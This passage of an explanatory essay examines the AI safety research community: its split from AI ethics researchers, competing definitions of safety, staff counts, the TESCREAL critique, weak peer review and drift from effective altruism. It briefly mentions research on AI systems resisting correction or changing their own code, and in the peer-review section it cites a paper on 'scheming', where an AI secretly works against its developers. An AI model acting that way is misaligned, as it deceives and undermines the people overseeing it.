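| Two ethics researchers | 36 |
| One of each | 17 |

About one in six collaborations were between people from different camps. If the same people had chosen their partners without regard to camp, about half would have been.

The links between the camps depend on a small number of people, and 5% of the papers account for over 85% of those links. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, about 4% of those on the map, the share of collaborations that were between the camps fell from 17% to 10%.

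The divide may be less sharp than it appears from these figures. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 2,328 had used keywords from both fields. The percentages are consistent with a division into only two camps, so the study may have left these authors out or assigned each of them to one camp. The study also excludes preprints and forum posts, where much of the safety community publishes. It classifies papers by topic, so it cannot show whether a safety author worries about extinction or has ties to effective altruists.

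Roytburg and Miller think the camps stay apart partly because each has a complaint about the other. Ethics researchers say that talk of extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming. Engineers say that demands for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model. Different training is another likely reason. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Technical researchers worked with other disciplines less often and tended to place less value on studies of human subjects. Most participants came through one conference meant to bring the two fields together, so people who avoid such events are probably under-represented.

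### Safety research without extinction

In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini quote Ahmed and colleagues' description of the field's members as people interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this matches how many researchers use the term "AI safety", but they prefer a broader definition that covers any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Work on bias, privacy and misinformation would then count as AI safety, and people who do it would have a stronger claim to be included when governments discuss AI safety.

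Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) show in *AI Safety for Everyone* how different the field looks under a broad definition. They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI whose titles, abstracts or keywords included words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers by following references from 11 influential works. They kept 383 of the resulting 2,783 candidates and sorted them by the risks each paper addressed.

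The largest of the eight groups deals with noisy or unusual data, such as a blurred photograph that a program misclassifies. Other groups deal with deliberate attacks, poor monitoring and unsafe experiments by a learning system. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", includes research on whether a machine will accept correction and what happens if it can change its own code. Yudkowsky was asking these questions in the early 2000s, so the topics that first brought donors to AI safety make up only a small part of this literature.

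The review supports its main claim that researchers do a great deal of safety work without needing to believe in extinction risk. It is weaker evidence about the community that Ahmed and colleagues studied because, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, it left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and missed many preprints. It also counts work such as making image software cope with blur, which the engineers involved might not consider AI safety. The search ended on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, so it missed the expansion that followed.

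The two definitions lead to different conclusions about effective altruists' influence. If AI safety includes all work on reliable software, they joined a large engineering tradition late and took over its name in public debate. If it means preventing catastrophe, they built most of the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the choice matters in practice because a field's boundaries help determine who gets funding and whom politicians consult.

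### How many people work on it

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, an EA Forum post, uses the narrower sense and counts staff at specialist organisations. It measures full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one. These are its estimates, with Roytburg and Miller's count of authors for comparison:

| What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Technical safety staff, 2022 | about 300 |
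| Technical safety staff, 2025 | about 600 |
| Policy, governance and advocacy staff, 2022 | about 100 |
| Policy, governance and advocacy staff, 2025 | 489 |
| Authors with papers only on safety, 2020–2025 | 9,634 |

Policy work grew much faster than technical research. The number of people listing AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar also rose, from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025. Authors outnumber technical staff by about 16 to 1, partly because the studies define safety differently and partly because someone who wrote one paper in 2021 counts as an author but not as staff. The forum's estimate is probably too low for late 2026, since Coefficient Giving has greatly increased its grants.

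It is harder to find out how many people in the field consider themselves effective altruists. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) received answers from about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. Their company, AE Studio, surveyed effective altruists at the same time, and *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* gives a combined total of about 375 respondents. When a reader asked how they had handled people in both groups, they replied that some overlap was unavoidable and that their main results held when they filtered the answers differently. A question about people's level of involvement in alignment separated the groups quite well, so the two groups are not interchangeable.

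Even a larger survey could miss people who share effective altruists' beliefs but reject the label. One person who commented on an earlier survey of the movement said they would never call themselves an effective altruist, however much they donated, because it sounded arrogant. The collapse of FTX has given such people another reason to avoid the label. Results also depend on who is surveyed. *Survey of AI safety* questioned people at an event on existential risk, and one reader of the results remarked that the guests had been "heavily selected for belief alignment" with effective altruists. The reply was that this was fair for such an event.

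### The claim of a single ideology

Critics call the movements behind AI safety TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect people to build superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and cosmism is close to extropianism. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, the former longtermist who found Bostrom's 1996 email, coined the acronym in 2023, according to DAIR's page *TESCREAL*. DAIR is a research institute that Gebru founded.

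DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises an argument that makes three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that the ideals behind much of the drive to build AGI have roots in twentieth-century British and American eugenics. The second is that, as a result, racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. The third is that these ideals motivate companies to build systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps the companies avoid blame.

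The best-known reply is Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. It appeared in Asterisk, which Open Philanthropy has funded, and mostly answers Torres.

Brennan says little about eugenics but does respond to Torres's historical claim that TESCREAL is a secular religion atheists invented to give their lives meaning. Brennan answers that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in their doing so.

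The eugenics claim fits some of the movements better than others. Transhumanists and eugenicists both wanted to improve human beings, Bostrom sent his racist email to the extropians' list, and Transformer notes that LessWrong still hosts posts on "techno-eugenics". Effective altruism began separately, with Singer's essay on famine and GiveWell's research on charities. Several founders of modern statistics were also eugenicists, but the origin of an idea is weak evidence about the people who hold it now.

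Brennan concedes that the acronym is useful to outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cause deaths, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that our descendants should spread to other stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

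But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI but reject transhumanism. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* similarly complains that using the label blames everyone in the group for its worst members. Brennan is probably right. The overlap in membership is well documented, but Gebru and Torres would need evidence about the attitudes of ordinary members, as well as the writings of prominent ones, to show that prejudice is widespread.

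In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres describes the dispute between people who promote AI and people who fear it as a quarrel within one family. Some of the history supports this, since fear of AI helped to motivate the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic. However, Brennan points out that many people who work on AI have never heard of the ideologies Torres describes. Google and Microsoft also had ordinary commercial reasons to invest. A theory that gives the same cause for building AGI and for trying to ban it doesn't explain why a particular person chose one or the other.

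The influence may also have run from donors to ideas. AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but objects to an exclusive focus on AGI. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. On this account, rich people in technology already wanted to build powerful machines and funded the philosophies that made the work seem important. That fits Thiel, who was impatient for the singularity, better than it fits Tallinn, whom Yudkowsky's essays seem to have persuaded.

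Torres also objects on moral grounds that people who dream of trillions of future lives may sacrifice people alive today. Brennan replies that philosophers of every kind invent repugnant thought experiments and that hardly anyone acts on them. Brennan also argues that longtermism gives people more reason to care about climate change, since Toby Ord puts the chance of climate change causing extinction at one in a thousand. People who disagree about whether to work on climate or AI mostly disagree about how likely each disaster is.

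Brennan's reply is less persuasive on Torres's own politics. Torres has called for a halt to technological innovation, and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies who need ventilators. That's a fair question for Torres, but the answer is irrelevant to where transhumanism came from or who funded AI safety.

Scholars still use the argument. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Black racism and AI, combines it with Ahmed and colleagues' account of the community. It claims that the community's way of calculating catastrophic harm has shaped AI companies' safety policies, which the companies wrote without consulting the public. That claim is easier to check than one about eugenic roots, and Karnofsky's role in Anthropic's safety policy gives it some support.

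### Research without reviewers

People inside the field also complain about how closed it is. Academics long dismissed worry about superintelligence as a fringe interest. Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Companies and nonprofits could also pay more and move faster than universities. Safety researchers therefore set up their own training, funding and places to publish.

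David Krueger, an AI professor who helped plan the British taskforce's work, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual conferences. One common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Others said they did not know how to write conference papers or were too busy.

Peer review is meant to put a paper before readers who have no reason to like it, because a group of friends may all make the same mistake. Transformer cites a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, to attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers badly wanted their animals to talk, and they read too much into the animals' behavior. A small, overlapping group of authors wrote most of the papers on scheming, and many in the group already expected AI to be dangerous.

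Another problem is repeated work. Researchers who study language software have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability "reinvent" existing methods because they don't follow mainstream conferences. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers associated with them.

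Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tried to measure how often anyone checks alignment research. None of the ten papers in a pilot sample cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine openly discussed risks or limitations. Allowing for the small sample, Navaie calculates that the true share of papers citing such a check is unlikely to be above 28%. Navaie was the only person who judged the papers and had no comparison group, so ordinary machine learning papers might have done no better.

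Peer review in computer science is slow and unpaid, and some reviewers hand the work to chatbots. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. Researchers of all kinds now post papers online before review. AI safety differs mainly in how many of its authors, readers and funders know one another. Forum discussions can be quick and thorough, but they mostly attract people who are already interested.

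AI companies can also screen their safety teams' papers before release. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that most of their comments were about appearances. According to another account from the company, claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers. Peer review cannot correct this, because reviewers never see papers the company does not release.

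### Moving away from effective altruism

Effective altruists have begun to worry that people in AI safety are moving away from their movement. In 2025, 80,000 Hours, which once ranked many causes, decided to concentrate on AI. A contributor to the movement's forum wrote that many people who used to call themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety.

The contributor illustrated the point with a lightly fictionalised retreat for a local group that had dropped effective altruism from its name. Only three or four of the 25 guests were vegetarian, whereas a few years earlier the contributor would have expected about 70%. A talk on giving away part of one's salary got polite nods and some irritation. The contributor had also met people who had finished BlueDot's introductory course but seemed never to have heard of existential risk. The course's summary of AI's dangers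 covered discrimination, copyright and privacy before catastrophe.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would probably welcome such a course. The contributor feared that organisations would soften their message to gain influence and then forget why they had wanted it. A commenter suggested this could happen if an organisation hires people for their expertise or connections, the new staff change its culture slightly, and those who cared most about extinction leave. Another possibility was that effective altruists who move into politics start to care about whatever impresses politicians.

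These stories are anecdotes, and they mix two kinds of change. Effective altruism has lost publicity but little influence if the same people keep their beliefs and drop the label, but its influence is shrinking if newcomers arrive with other beliefs. Applications to MATS, the research training programme, have risen about twentyfold in three years, far more than the movement's own members could account for, so newcomers with other beliefs probably explain some of the change.

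AI safety's funders have changed less than the people who work in it. Transformer reports that funders with strong ties to effective altruism still dominate the field, although the movement supplies only a small part of the money for global health and animal welfare. Newcomers who have never heard of longtermism may still need grants from people who took up AI safety because of it.
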